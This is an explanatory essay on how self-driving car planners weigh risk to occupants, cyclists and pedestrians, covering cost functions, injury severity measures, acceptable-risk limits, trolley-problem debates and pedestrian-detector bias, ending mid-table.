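# Whose interests should a self-driving car serve? How the best outcome depends on who is counted

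## What does a self-driving car decide about people's safety?

A self-driving car's software does all the driving, so nobody inside needs to watch the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, already sells rides in such cars in several American cities. The software decides how fast to go, how much room to leave and when to brake. Each of these choices changes the chance of injury for the car's occupants or for people outside it, such as pedestrians, cyclists, and the drivers and passengers of other vehicles. A choice that is good for one of these people can be bad for another. Giving a cyclist more room may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic, and approaching a crossing slowly makes the occupants' trip longer.

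Legal scholars took up these conflicts first. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Much of the debate in those years focused on cases in which a crash is certain and the software picks the victim. Such cases are rare in ordinary driving, so it helps to start with how the software picks a path.

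### How the planner picks a path

A part of the software called the planner makes the choice. Cameras, radar and laser sensors supply raw data, which a perception system turns into a list of objects, such as a truck, a cyclist and a wall. The planner then works in a loop.

The car's planner begins by generating candidate trajectories, each of which specifies the car's position and speed at each moment of the next few seconds. One common method describes position by distance along the road and sideways offset from a reference line (Frenet coordinates), then combines different final offsets, final speeds and durations. Seven offsets, ten speeds and three durations make 210 candidates. The planner throws out those that the car could not physically follow. Meanwhile, a prediction model estimates what everybody else will do in the same few seconds, usually as probabilities. For example, a cyclist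 will most likely ride straight on but may swing out around a parked van.

Next, a formula called the cost function scores each remaining trajectory by adding up penalties for things the designers want the car to avoid, such as collisions, harsh braking, delay and breaches of traffic rules. The car picks the trajectory with the lowest score and follows it for a fraction of a second, then the loop starts again with new sensor data.

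*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a research planner whose code, available on GitHub, combines a neural network for prediction with a planner that uses Frenet coordinates. Other planners learn from recordings of human driving, and their penalties may not be written down anywhere.

### Risk and the cost function

In everyday speech "risk" can mean a bad event, its cause or its probability. Risk analysts mean something narrower, the expected harm: the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury it would cause. (How to put a number on severity is a question of its own, which the next section takes up.) For a person $i$ and a trajectory $\tau$, the risk is

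$$R_i(\tau)=\sum_c P(c\mid\tau)\,S_i(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the collisions that might happen, $P$ is the probability of each, and $S_i$ is how badly it would injure that person. A simple cost function then takes the form

$$J(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,R_i(\tau)+\text{penalties for delay, discomfort and broken rules}$$

with a weight $w_i$ for each person. Real planners differ in how much of this they spell out.

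In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transport engineer Goodall (2016) illustrates how uncertain a car's information can be. The software might estimate a 90 percent chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70 percent chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98 percent chance that the car's blind spot is clear. That makes a 63 percent chance (0.9 × 0.7) that someone runs into the road, and a 2 percent chance that the car would hit another vehicle if it changed lanes. Whether it should change lanes still depends on who would be hurt in each collision and how badly.

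Goodall also reprints a table from a 2015 Google patent that is close to a cost function. The inventors imagine a car stuck behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving left would improve the view, at some risk. They give "hitting pedestrian who runs into the middle of the road" a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view of one camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, so its penalty is also 1. If the car is due to turn right at the light, interfering with that plan has a penalty of 50, about six times all the other penalties combined. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples and may not match anything in use. Still, every line of the table involves a moral judgment. The magnitude for hitting a pedestrian is five times that for colliding with an oncoming vehicle, and the table doesn't show whether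 the 10,000 for being hit from behind includes the other driver's injuries.

### Moving risk without a crash

Goodall discusses a second patent, which covers where a car drives within its lane. A self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It edges away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less damage overall. Goodall points out that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been asked.

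The conflict is sharper when the small car is replaced by a cyclist. The Bavarian research institute bidt notes that a smaller gap raises both the probability of hitting the cyclist and the expected damage to her. Here are some invented figures, per million passes, for a car passing between a truck and a cyclist. Severity runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), and the truck driver is safe in either case.

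| | Centre of the lane | 30 cm closer to the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclist's risk (severity 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Collisions with the truck | 1 | 3 |
| Occupant's risk (severity 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the two risks | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Nearly every pass ends without a collision, whichever position the car takes. But the 30-centimetre shift halves the cyclist's risk and triples the occupant's. A human driver makes this choice by feel and may choose differently from day to day, whereas engineers set the software's choice in advance and every car with that software repeats it. Over 100 million passes, the shift would prevent 100 collisions with cyclists and add 200 with trucks.

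### Four questions in one

People often ask whose values a self-driving car should follow. That question combines at least four others, which we can distinguish using the lane example.

One choice the designers make is whether to minimise collisions or expected harm. Driving in the centre of the lane leads to fewer collisions than the shifted position (three per million compared with four) but more expected harm (1.2 compared with 1.1).

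Another choice is whose risk to include in the cost function. A planner that includes only the occupant's risk keeps the car in the centre of the lane, but it moves the car over if a cyclist's risk is included too.

The choice also depends on how we combine the harms to the people counted. Adding them favours the shift. Doubling the occupant's risk before adding favours the centre, which then scores 1.4 against 1.7 for the shifted position. Minimising the largest individual risk favours the shift again, because that risk is 0.6 in the shifted position and 1.0 in the centre. So three kinds of assumption that sound technical can each change where the car drives. They appear in the formula as $S_i$, the list of people that $i$ runs over, and the weights and summation sign.

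The last question is who has the right to decide the other three. It could be the occupant, the owner, the manufacturer or the legislature, and none of the figures in the table help answer this.

Whose moral views set a car's rule is a separate question from whose interests the car serves, though the two are easy to confuse. An owner who cares a great deal about cyclists could use her own views to choose a setting that protects them at greater risk to herself. A parliament could pass a law under which every car puts its occupants first. Letting more people decide doesn't automatically mean that more people's interests count, since a majority made up of drivers might vote to give a cyclist's risk half weight.

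Goodall draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes three parties to any decision about risk: those exposed to it, those who benefit, and those who decide. The occupant and the cyclist are both exposed, but only the occupant benefits from this trip. One of Hansson's questions is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. Here it does, because the manufacturer both decides and profits.

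### Are crash dilemmas the wrong subject?

Most of the early writing on these decisions used the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and later philosophers varied. A runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, a child is in the road in front of a tunnel, and the car cannot stop in time. It can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant.

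Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids criticized the comparison with trolley cases in 2016, on grounds that Nyholm restates in his survey. They argued that trolley cases include only a few of the morally relevant facts present in real traffic. These cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility, which is central after any real crash. And they assume that everyone knows the outcome of each option, while the people who program a car must work with probabilities about situations that have not yet arisen.

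Other critics doubt that such cases can occur. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car will rarely be moving fast enough to face a dilemma while still having enough control to make a meaningful choice. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich called extreme situations a distraction from the hard questions in mundane ones, such as how a car should behave at a crosswalk. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), used vehicle dynamics to argue that the best response in all these imagined cases is the hardest possible emergency stop. Physics partly supports her argument, because tyres have limited grip and any grip used for turning is unavailable for braking.

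In August 2026 the French motoring site Caradisiac reported that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, had repeated the claim. He considers the dilemma a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could never get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident. Caradisiac titled the article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"), but ended its summary with a sceptical "Really?"

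Cars already on the road fall well short of the ideal. Luiza Hatlestad, a climate campaigner critical of robotaxis, recounts in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) how Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. Three cars later drove into another closure, and California barred the company from every freeway in the state. Even with perfect engineering, a car would have to crawl past every parked van to rule out hitting a child who steps out from behind one. That would delay the occupant and everyone behind, while going faster would leave the child in some danger. Choosing a speed that avoids the dilemma therefore still means deciding how to divide delay and danger among these people.

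The speed a car's software chooses before an emergency can determine whether the car hits someone. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child walking to school in Santa Monica, apparently without doing much harm. According to College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph, where the limit with children present is 15, and braked to 6. It did what Davnall recommends, and nobody had to choose a victim. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Here that amount was 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. If 6 mph was the speed at contact, a car braking just as hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child.

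### Keeling's replies

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sorts the objections into four arguments and answers each.

Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful even if they never happen, though he could also offer a plausible example, such as a bus that swerves across a two-lane bridge into the car's path. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, describes real gases well enough to be useful. Similarly, a trolley case isolates one feature of an action to see whether that feature matters morally. Keeling uses one to test a claim by Julian de Freitas and two co-authors that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcycle will kill several pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, only he will die. If harm were all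 that mattered, the car would have to accelerate, which Keeling thinks is too much to demand. So something else matters too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. This is a problem for planners because a plain sum of risks doesn't account for how a harm comes about.

A second argument says that trolley cases differ morally from real collisions. In its simple version the complaint is that they leave out facts such as who caused the danger. Keeling answers that an extra relevant fact does not make the first one irrelevant. The better version comes from Nyholm and Smids, who hold that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of choice under uncertainty, in which the car should take the action $a$ that maximises

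$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a way the world might turn out, $cr$ is the degree of belief that it will turn out that way, and $u$ is the moral value of the outcome $x_i$ that the action would then produce. $cr$ accounts for uncertainty. Trolley cases help to determine $u$, which nobody can calculate an expected value without.

This is a good answer, but it assumes that the two factors can be cleanly separated, which Goodall gives us reason to doubt. He suggests that the weight we give a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, since societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of statistical deaths. If he is right, we cannot judge a one-in-a-million risk of death just by taking our judgement about certain death and multiplying by the probability. Keeling defines outcomes very broadly, so he could count exposure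 to a grave risk as part of the outcome. But then we could not use a case without risk to work out how much that exposure matters.

Keeling partly accepts the argument that cars cannot deliberate in this way. Critics say that trolley cases suit software that follows explicit rules, while modern systems learn their behaviour through neural networks. He agrees that this objection defeats any proposal to feed trolley cases into a crash algorithm. But he defends using the cases to work out what makes an action right, which engineers and others can then take into account in the design. This is easier than the critics suggest when a planner has a written cost function, because engineers can adjust its weights to reflect such conclusions. The objection is stronger for a planner that has learned from human driving.

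The last argument is that trolley cases give a moral answer where society needs a political one. Himmelreich stresses that people disagree about moral principles and that the rule for cars needs broad acceptance. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. His point is that settling who may decide does not settle the other three of the four questions. That seems right, but a sound argument about how to weigh a cyclist's risk also doesn't give anyone the authority to impose the result.

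Nyholm (2023) has since softened his position. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, he holds that the comparison with the trolley problem is bound to be useful at least indirectly, because listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes.

### From dilemmas to risk management

Goodall would keep trolley cases as a stress test to find problems before a car is on the road. For example, a car that always minimises total harm, and that must hit one of two motorcyclists, will aim for the one with the helmet. For most decisions he proposes risk management, in which the car lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the magnitude of each outcome by its likelihood, and compares the totals. This method always yields an action, and investigators can trace the calculation after a crash. He contrasts it with a scheme of ranked rules by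 Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall argues that such a car might speed up for a 1 percent chance of missing another vehicle when it could have braked and accepted a mild collision.

Someone still has to choose the magnitudes used in risk management, though, and any partiality in those choices carries over into the car's decisions. Risk management also doesn't eliminate the dilemmas. If the probabilities in the truck and cyclist example rise from two in a million to one in a thousand to one in two, the planner still scores trajectories with the same cost function. As the probabilities approach one, it faces a trolley case. The rare dilemma is therefore an extreme version of a choice that the software makes several times a second. Unless the manufacturer writes a separate rule for emergencies,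 whoever sets the weights for lane position also determines whom the car will hit.

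## What should be measured: death, injury, risk or something wider?

A planner can't multiply the probability of a collision by its severity until somebody chooses a unit for severity. Deaths are the simplest unit, because they are easy to define and the police record nearly all of them. But most people hurt in crashes survive, and a planner that counted only deaths would assign no harm to a crash that leaves a cyclist unable to walk.

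Counting deaths also favours people who are more likely to die in a crash. According to figures from the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, cited by Goodall, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old, a woman 28 percent more likely than a man, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one. A planner that used these figures to minimise deaths would give older people, women and drunk people slightly more room.

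Another unit is the probability of a serious injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use, runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). MAIS3+ means a person's worst injury is level 3 (serious) or above. This unit includes disabling injuries, but it counts a broken thigh the same as a death and ignores level 2 injuries, however many there are. It therefore favours people who are likely to be badly hurt and survive, such as belted car occupants, over those more likely to die, such as pedestrians.

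The US Department of Transportation's 2011 guidance avoids the MAIS3+ threshold by treating each injury level as a fraction of a death: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for moderate, 0.105 for serious, 0.266 for severe and 0.593 for critical. Suppose one trajectory would kill one person and another would seriously injure two. Counting MAIS3+ injuries favours the trajectory that kills (one against two), but the department's fractions favour the one that injures, because two serious injuries add up to 0.21 of a death.

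### Years of life

We could instead count the years of life lost in a crash. This favours the young, who have more years to lose, and can reverse the ranking we get from counting deaths. Suppose a 20-year-old with 60 years left to live would have a 10 percent chance of dying if hit, and a 70-year-old with 15 years left would have a 30 percent chance. Hitting the older person causes three times as many expected deaths (0.3 against 0.1) but fewer expected years of life lost (4.5 against 6).

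Quality-adjusted life-years also take account of injury. Each year counts for between 0 and 1, depending on the person's health. An injury that reduces the 20-year-old's health from 1 to 0.6 for the rest of her life costs 24 such years, more than the death of the 70-year-old. The drawback is that someone who already has a disability has fewer quality-adjusted years to lose, so the planner would protect her less than a healthy person of the same age. (Whether a car may ever give people priority by age is a question for a later section.)

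### Money

Governments often put a money value on preventing a death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $94 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. The US government recommended this figure, called the value of a statistical life, in 2015. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* provides for annual updates as prices and real incomes change.

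Using each person's own willingness to pay would make this measure favour the rich, who can pay more for safety. A single average figure avoids that, but people still dispute whether it should vary with age. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a value for children about double the adult one. A 2026 Federal Register notice quotes the economist Kip Viscusi telling the Commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

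Measuring harm in money also puts injuries on the same scale as property. At $9.4 million per death, a minor injury is valued at $28,200. A planner that priced everything in dollars would therefore accept a minor injury to a pedestrian to avoid destroying a $40,000 car. Most people would find that wrong, and we can prevent it by leaving property out of the measure.

### A severity model in use

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues leaves property out. It puts severity on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), and it has to do so fast enough to score many trajectories at every step. It first calculates how abruptly each party's speed changes in the crash. For party A in a collision with party B,

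$$\Delta v_A=u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},\qquad u^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed before the crash and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The quantity $u$ is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction is B's share of their combined mass. The formula follows from the conservation of momentum if the two stick together after the impact.

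When a 2,000 kg SUV and a 1,000 kg car crash head-on at 15 m/s (54 km/h) each, their relative speed is 30 m/s. The SUV's velocity changes by a third of that, 10 m/s, and the car's by two thirds, 20 m/s. If the SUV hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 14 m/s, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 13.5 m/s and the SUV's by about 0.5 m/s.

The planner then converts the change of speed into harm with a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens out near 1:

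$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to crash reports that the US road safety agency collects, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. $H$ is the estimated probability of a MAIS3+ injury.

The table applies the curve to the two crashes, with invented coefficients ($c_1=0.25$ and $c_{\text{area}}=0$ throughout, $c_0=5$ for occupants and 3 for the pedestrian). The last column uses a formula from *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) for deaths of car occupants in frontal crashes, $(\Delta v/71)^4$, where $\Delta v$ is the change of speed in miles per hour.

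| | Change of speed | Serious injury or worse | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUV occupant, head-on crash | 10 m/s | 8% | 1% |
| Small-car occupant, head-on crash | 20 m/s | 50% | 16% |
| SUV occupant, pedestrian crash | 0.5 m/s | under 1% | almost 0 |
| Pedestrian | 13.5 m/s | 59% | formula does not apply |

The same event therefore has a different outcome for each party. A planner can't assign one severity to "collision with pedestrian", because the pedestrian will probably be seriously injured while the SUV's occupant barely feels the impact.

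The table also shows that deaths rise faster with speed than serious injuries do. Seven crashes like the SUV occupant's cause slightly more expected serious injuries than one like the small-car occupant's (0.53 against 0.50), but less than half as many expected deaths (0.07 against 0.16). Counting deaths rather than serious injuries therefore favors several mild crashes over one violent crash in more cases.

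Differences in vehicle mass can put poorer people at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. If a self-driving SUV must hit either the small car or another SUV at these speeds, its own occupant is better off hitting the small car, because the occupant's velocity then changes by 10 m/s instead of 15. But the change for the small car's occupants is 20 m/s, compared with 15 for the second SUV's occupants if that were hit instead. In a milder version that Goodall describes, a self-driving car might keep a longer gap behind the vehicles that do the most damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy. More of its crashes would then involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may be disproportionately poor.

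### What the model leaves out

Besides property, Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age, gender and quality of life, in line with the recommendations of ethics committees and the law in many countries. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But any cost function has to weight the two somehow, and since $H$ counts every injury from level 3 upwards alike, the planner in effect treats them as equal. This matters more when the planner compares a rare, violent crash with a frequent, mild one than when it compares crashes of the same kind, because among similar crashes a higher probability of serious injury usually comes with a higher probability of death.

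Leaving age out also biases the measure, in favour of robust people. The curve describes an average person in the crash data, so it understates the danger to a frail 80-year-old and overstates it for a healthy 20-year-old. We might accept this error for the sake of equal treatment.

The data can also introduce an unintended bias. Every moving car in the crash reports has a driver, but the passenger seat is often empty, so impacts on the driver's side look more harmful than impacts on the passenger's side. A planner that learned this pattern would favor impacts on the passenger's side even when a passenger is sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the bias by treating the two sides of the car as mirror images.

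### Does severity need a probability?

Some proposals compare only the severity of injuries. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) considers a car with two occupants that must hit either two pedestrians or a rigid barrier. Two people are at risk either way, so it proposes predicting the injuries in each case and steering towards the less severe. That works when a crash is certain. In ordinary driving, a car that ignored probability would avoid a very unlikely fatal crash even if doing so meant frequent broken legs. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore multiply severity by probability to get expected harm, and Li and Okhrin (2025) also combine them in the cost function they use to train a planner.

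Multiplying probability by severity is only one way to summarise an uncertain injury. In an invented example, trajectory A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash with severity 1, and trajectory B has a 1 in 100 chance of a crash with severity 0.02.

| | A | B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.02 | B |
| Value at risk (harm that the car stays within 99.9% of the time) | 0 | 0.02 | A |
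| Conditional value at risk (average over the worst 0.1% of cases) | 0.1 | 0.02 | B |

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares these same four measures on a set of trajectories. It finds that the ranking of the trajectories depends on which measure we use and how much risk we accept, and that no trajectory is best under all four. Still, I think expected harm is the best measure for a car whose software drives millions of trips. Over that many trips, the number of injuries will be close to the expected number, so a fleet that follows any other measure will usually hurt more people or hurt them worse. The main argument for the other measures is fairness to the person who bears the worst outcome.

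### Estimated risk and perceived risk

All of these measures rely on the car's own estimate of what will happen. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this estimate is not enough. In their example, a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in ahead of it. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so its estimate that the manoeuvre is safe may be correct. But to the driver of the slower vehicle, the car appears suddenly, and she feels that she was in danger.

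A cyclist's fright matters partly because she may brake or swerve and cause a crash. A good prediction model would include that possibility in the probability of a collision. But fright is also unpleasant in itself, and a cyclist who often feels it may give up cycling. A wider measure of welfare could include these harms, which an injury scale leaves out.

If we simply counted fear, though, we would favour anxious people over unaware ones. A child who runs out without looking, for example, isn't afraid of the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling how well the other person can predict the car's movements, rather than what that person feels. On that approach, a pedestrian looking at her phone should get more room. In one of their simulations, a car merges into a narrow gap when the other drivers can predict it well and waits for a larger gap when they can't.

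A self-driving car cannot directly know what other road users see or expect. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that other road users expect the car, on average, to do what it plans to do, and that only their uncertainty varies. This assumption is doubtful in the blind-spot case, where the driver doesn't expect a car at all. The researchers also had to set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how others predict a self-driving car's behaviour are still at an early stage.

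They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring how severity and uncertainty differ between road users. The criticism seems wrong about severity, because the change-of-speed formula gives each party its own value, but it is right about uncertainty.

The car should estimate the probability of a collision from the best information it has, even if other people know less. Otherwise it might choose a manoeuvre that looks safer to the other driver but is more likely to injure her. It is better to treat fear as a separate, smaller harm with its own weight in the cost function.

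### How much time is a risk worth?

A wider measure would also include delay and comfort. The cost function of Geisslinger and colleagues has terms for both, but they cover only how quickly the self-driving car makes progress and how smoothly it accelerates. They don't count the time a pedestrian loses when she has to wait longer to cross. Such a welfare measure favours the occupant unless the designers add other people's delay and discomfort.

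Governments already trade time against safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, so officials need a value for the delay. Goodall puts the 2015 value at $13.30 per person per hour. If a death is valued at $9.4 million, it counts the same as about 707,000 hours of travel time, or 81 years of non-stop travel. A one-in-a-million risk of death counts the same as 42 minutes.

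In the earlier case of the child who might step out from behind a parked van, suppose slowing down delays the occupant and nine people in the cars behind by six seconds each. The total delay is one minute, worth about 22 cents. On these figures, the car should slow down if doing so reduces the chance of killing a child by more than 1 in 42 million.

This is a useful check on whether a planner is absurdly cautious or rash, but it doesn't show that the trade is fair. The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk, so it suits an occupant who accepts a little danger to get home sooner, but the child behind the van gains nothing from the minute that other people save. Goodall also stresses that the figure is a tool for planning safety improvements, and that paying $9.4 million doesn't make it legal to kill someone.

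### A limit on acceptable risk

A car can't drive without some risk, so demanding zero risk doesn't avoid the trade-off. Geisslinger and colleagues predict where each road user will be with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which never falls quite to zero. Every trajectory near other people therefore has some probability of a collision. A robot allowed to take only zero-risk paths will find none and stop, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. Stopping also carries risk, since on a fast road another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

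Geisslinger and colleagues instead set a maximum acceptable risk. Their planner sorts trajectories into four levels: those the car physically can't follow, those that lead to a collision, those whose risk exceeds the maximum, and valid ones. If any are valid, it chooses among them by weighing risk, travel time and comfort. For example, a car behind a cyclist may not overtake her if doing so would exceed the maximum risk, however long it has been waiting, because staying behind her is a valid trajectory. If no trajectory is valid, the planner considers only risk.

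The limit thus prevents a large time saving from justifying a large risk. It leaves open how to weigh time against risk below the limit, and it lets a tiny difference in risk change the decision at the threshold. If the limit is one in a million, the car may not overtake when the risk is 1.01 in a million, but it may do so to save a few seconds when the risk is 0.99 in a million.

Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the limit, and don't propose a value themselves. They point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances already set an acceptable risk implicitly. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) looks for a number by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport, and by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. In its 2,000 simulated scenarios,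 lower limits could reduce the risks the planner took.

*The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) disputes the idea that today's road risk is a suitable benchmark because people seem to accept it. Medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces have predefined risk limits, which seem to apply where people are passively exposed to a danger. Road safety has traditionally treated road users as active participants who accept the current risk, but the chapter argues that in most cases we should see them as passive victims of the safety measures that others provide. This applies especially to the occupant of a self-driving car, who has no steering wheel, and to a pedestrian, who didn't choose the trip.

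Rail safety limits already differ between groups of people. Global Railway Review describes a limit of one death per 10,000 train drivers a year and a separate limit for commuters, who have less influence over an accident and less choice about their exposure to risk.

An annual limit is hard to convert into one for a single manoeuvre. If someone makes 500 car trips a year with 200 manoeuvres on each, guaranteeing that her annual risk of death stays within the train driver's limit would mean capping the risk of each of those 100,000 manoeuvres at one in a billion. If the planner allowed one in a million, her annual risk could reach one in ten without any manoeuvre exceeding the limit. Most manoeuvres would be far below the limit, so the real total would be much smaller, but the limit wouldn't ensure that. The gap between the limit for one manoeuvre and the total risk is wider for a pedestrian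 on a busy street, because she may meet hundreds of self-driving cars in a day and each car's planner checks only the risk it adds.

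## Who is counted, in one manoeuvre and across a whole fleet?

A planner needs a list of the people whose harm counts, as well as a unit of harm, and the list can matter as much as the unit. In an invented example, a self-driving car with one occupant is on a country road when a cyclist ahead swerves into the middle of the lane to avoid a pothole. A car carrying a driver and a passenger is coming the other way, and the verge beside the lane drops into a ditch. The self-driving car can brake in its lane (A), move towards the oncoming lane (B) or leave the road (C). The table gives each person's risk over 10,000 such encounters, on the same severity scale as in the lane example. A risk of 12 could mean 24 collisions, each with a severity of 0.5.

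| | Occupant | Cyclist | Other driver | Other passenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: brake in lane | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B: move towards the oncoming lane | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C: leave the road | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to combine these figures is the total-risk rule, which adds up the risks to the people counted and selects the trajectory with the lowest total. A later section compares it with other rules. Here is what it selects with five different lists of people.

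| People counted | A | B | C | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupant only | 2 | 6 | 12 | A |
| People outside only | 12 | 9 | 0 | C |
| Occupant and cyclist | 14 | 7 | 12 | B |
| Everyone | 14 | 15 | 12 | C |
| Everyone, with the other car as one unit | 14 | 11 | 12 | B |

Each manoeuvre scores best under at least one choice of who is counted, though nobody's risk has changed. When the planner counts only the occupant and the cyclist, it puts a risk of 8 on the two people in the oncoming car and leaves that risk out of the score, even though this choice looks generous next to counting the occupant alone. When everyone is counted, driving into the ditch scores best by a small margin, and the occupant bears all the risk. This raises the question of whether a car may favour the people inside it, which is the subject of the next section.

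A programmer could end up with the odd-looking count in the last row by accident. The perception system lists the oncoming car as a single object, so adding up one risk per object counts the two people in it as one.

### How many people are in a car?

To avoid that mistake, the planner has to estimate how many people are in the other car. With $n$ people in it, B scores $7+4n$, so the planner chooses B over C only if $n$ is below 1.25. If a camera detects the driver through the windscreen but misses a child in the back seat, as it may, the planner will choose B again. Instead, the designers could assume an average number of people per car. With any average above 1.25, the planner chooses C, which is right for the car in the example but wrong for one with only a driver. The same average would badly understate the harm of hitting a full minibus.

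A self-driving car can count its own occupants, for example with seat-belt sensors, much more reliably than it can count the people in other vehicles. Adding a second occupant with the same risks as the first changes the scores to 16, 21 and 24, which makes A the best option. This result is reasonable if the planner counts everybody equally well. If it counts each person inside the car but only one person per vehicle outside, the occupants get an advantage that nobody wrote into the weights.

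Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) often have nobody inside, because they drive empty between customers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52.1 percent of the driverless crashes in US federal reports involved an empty car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) looked at 64 of Waymo's more substantial crashes and found nobody inside the car in 31 of them. An empty car has no occupant's risk to add, so C scores zero in the example and the car should take the ditch, where the only loss is the car itself.

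### People the sensors miss

The planner leaves out anyone the perception system fails to detect. Without the cyclist, A scores 2, B scores 14 and C scores 12, so the planner selects A, the most dangerous manoeuvre for her. In practice the car would not brake for her either, so her real risk would be higher than 12.

The software is often only partly confident that the object ahead is a person. A planner that calculates expected harm multiplies her risk by that confidence, $p$. A scores $2+12p$ while C still scores 12, so the planner chooses A whenever $p$ is below about 83 percent. If she really is on the road, low confidence has the same effect as giving her risk a low weight.

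Several research groups have tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some people more than others. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) cites the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of what can happen when a detector has low confidence. Its audit found that the best detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children.

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, of eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. A pedestrian counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than half. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people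 than for light-skinned people.

The skin-tone result did not hold in the revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, where the average gap is 0.44 points in the opposite direction. Three of the eight detectors show a significant difference, and all three miss light-skinned people more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still lists a higher miss rate for darker skin among the biases that earlier studies have found.

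The result for age held up in the revised version, where all eight detectors miss significantly more children than adults. The table shows the percentage of people missed by three of the detectors and the average for all eight.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
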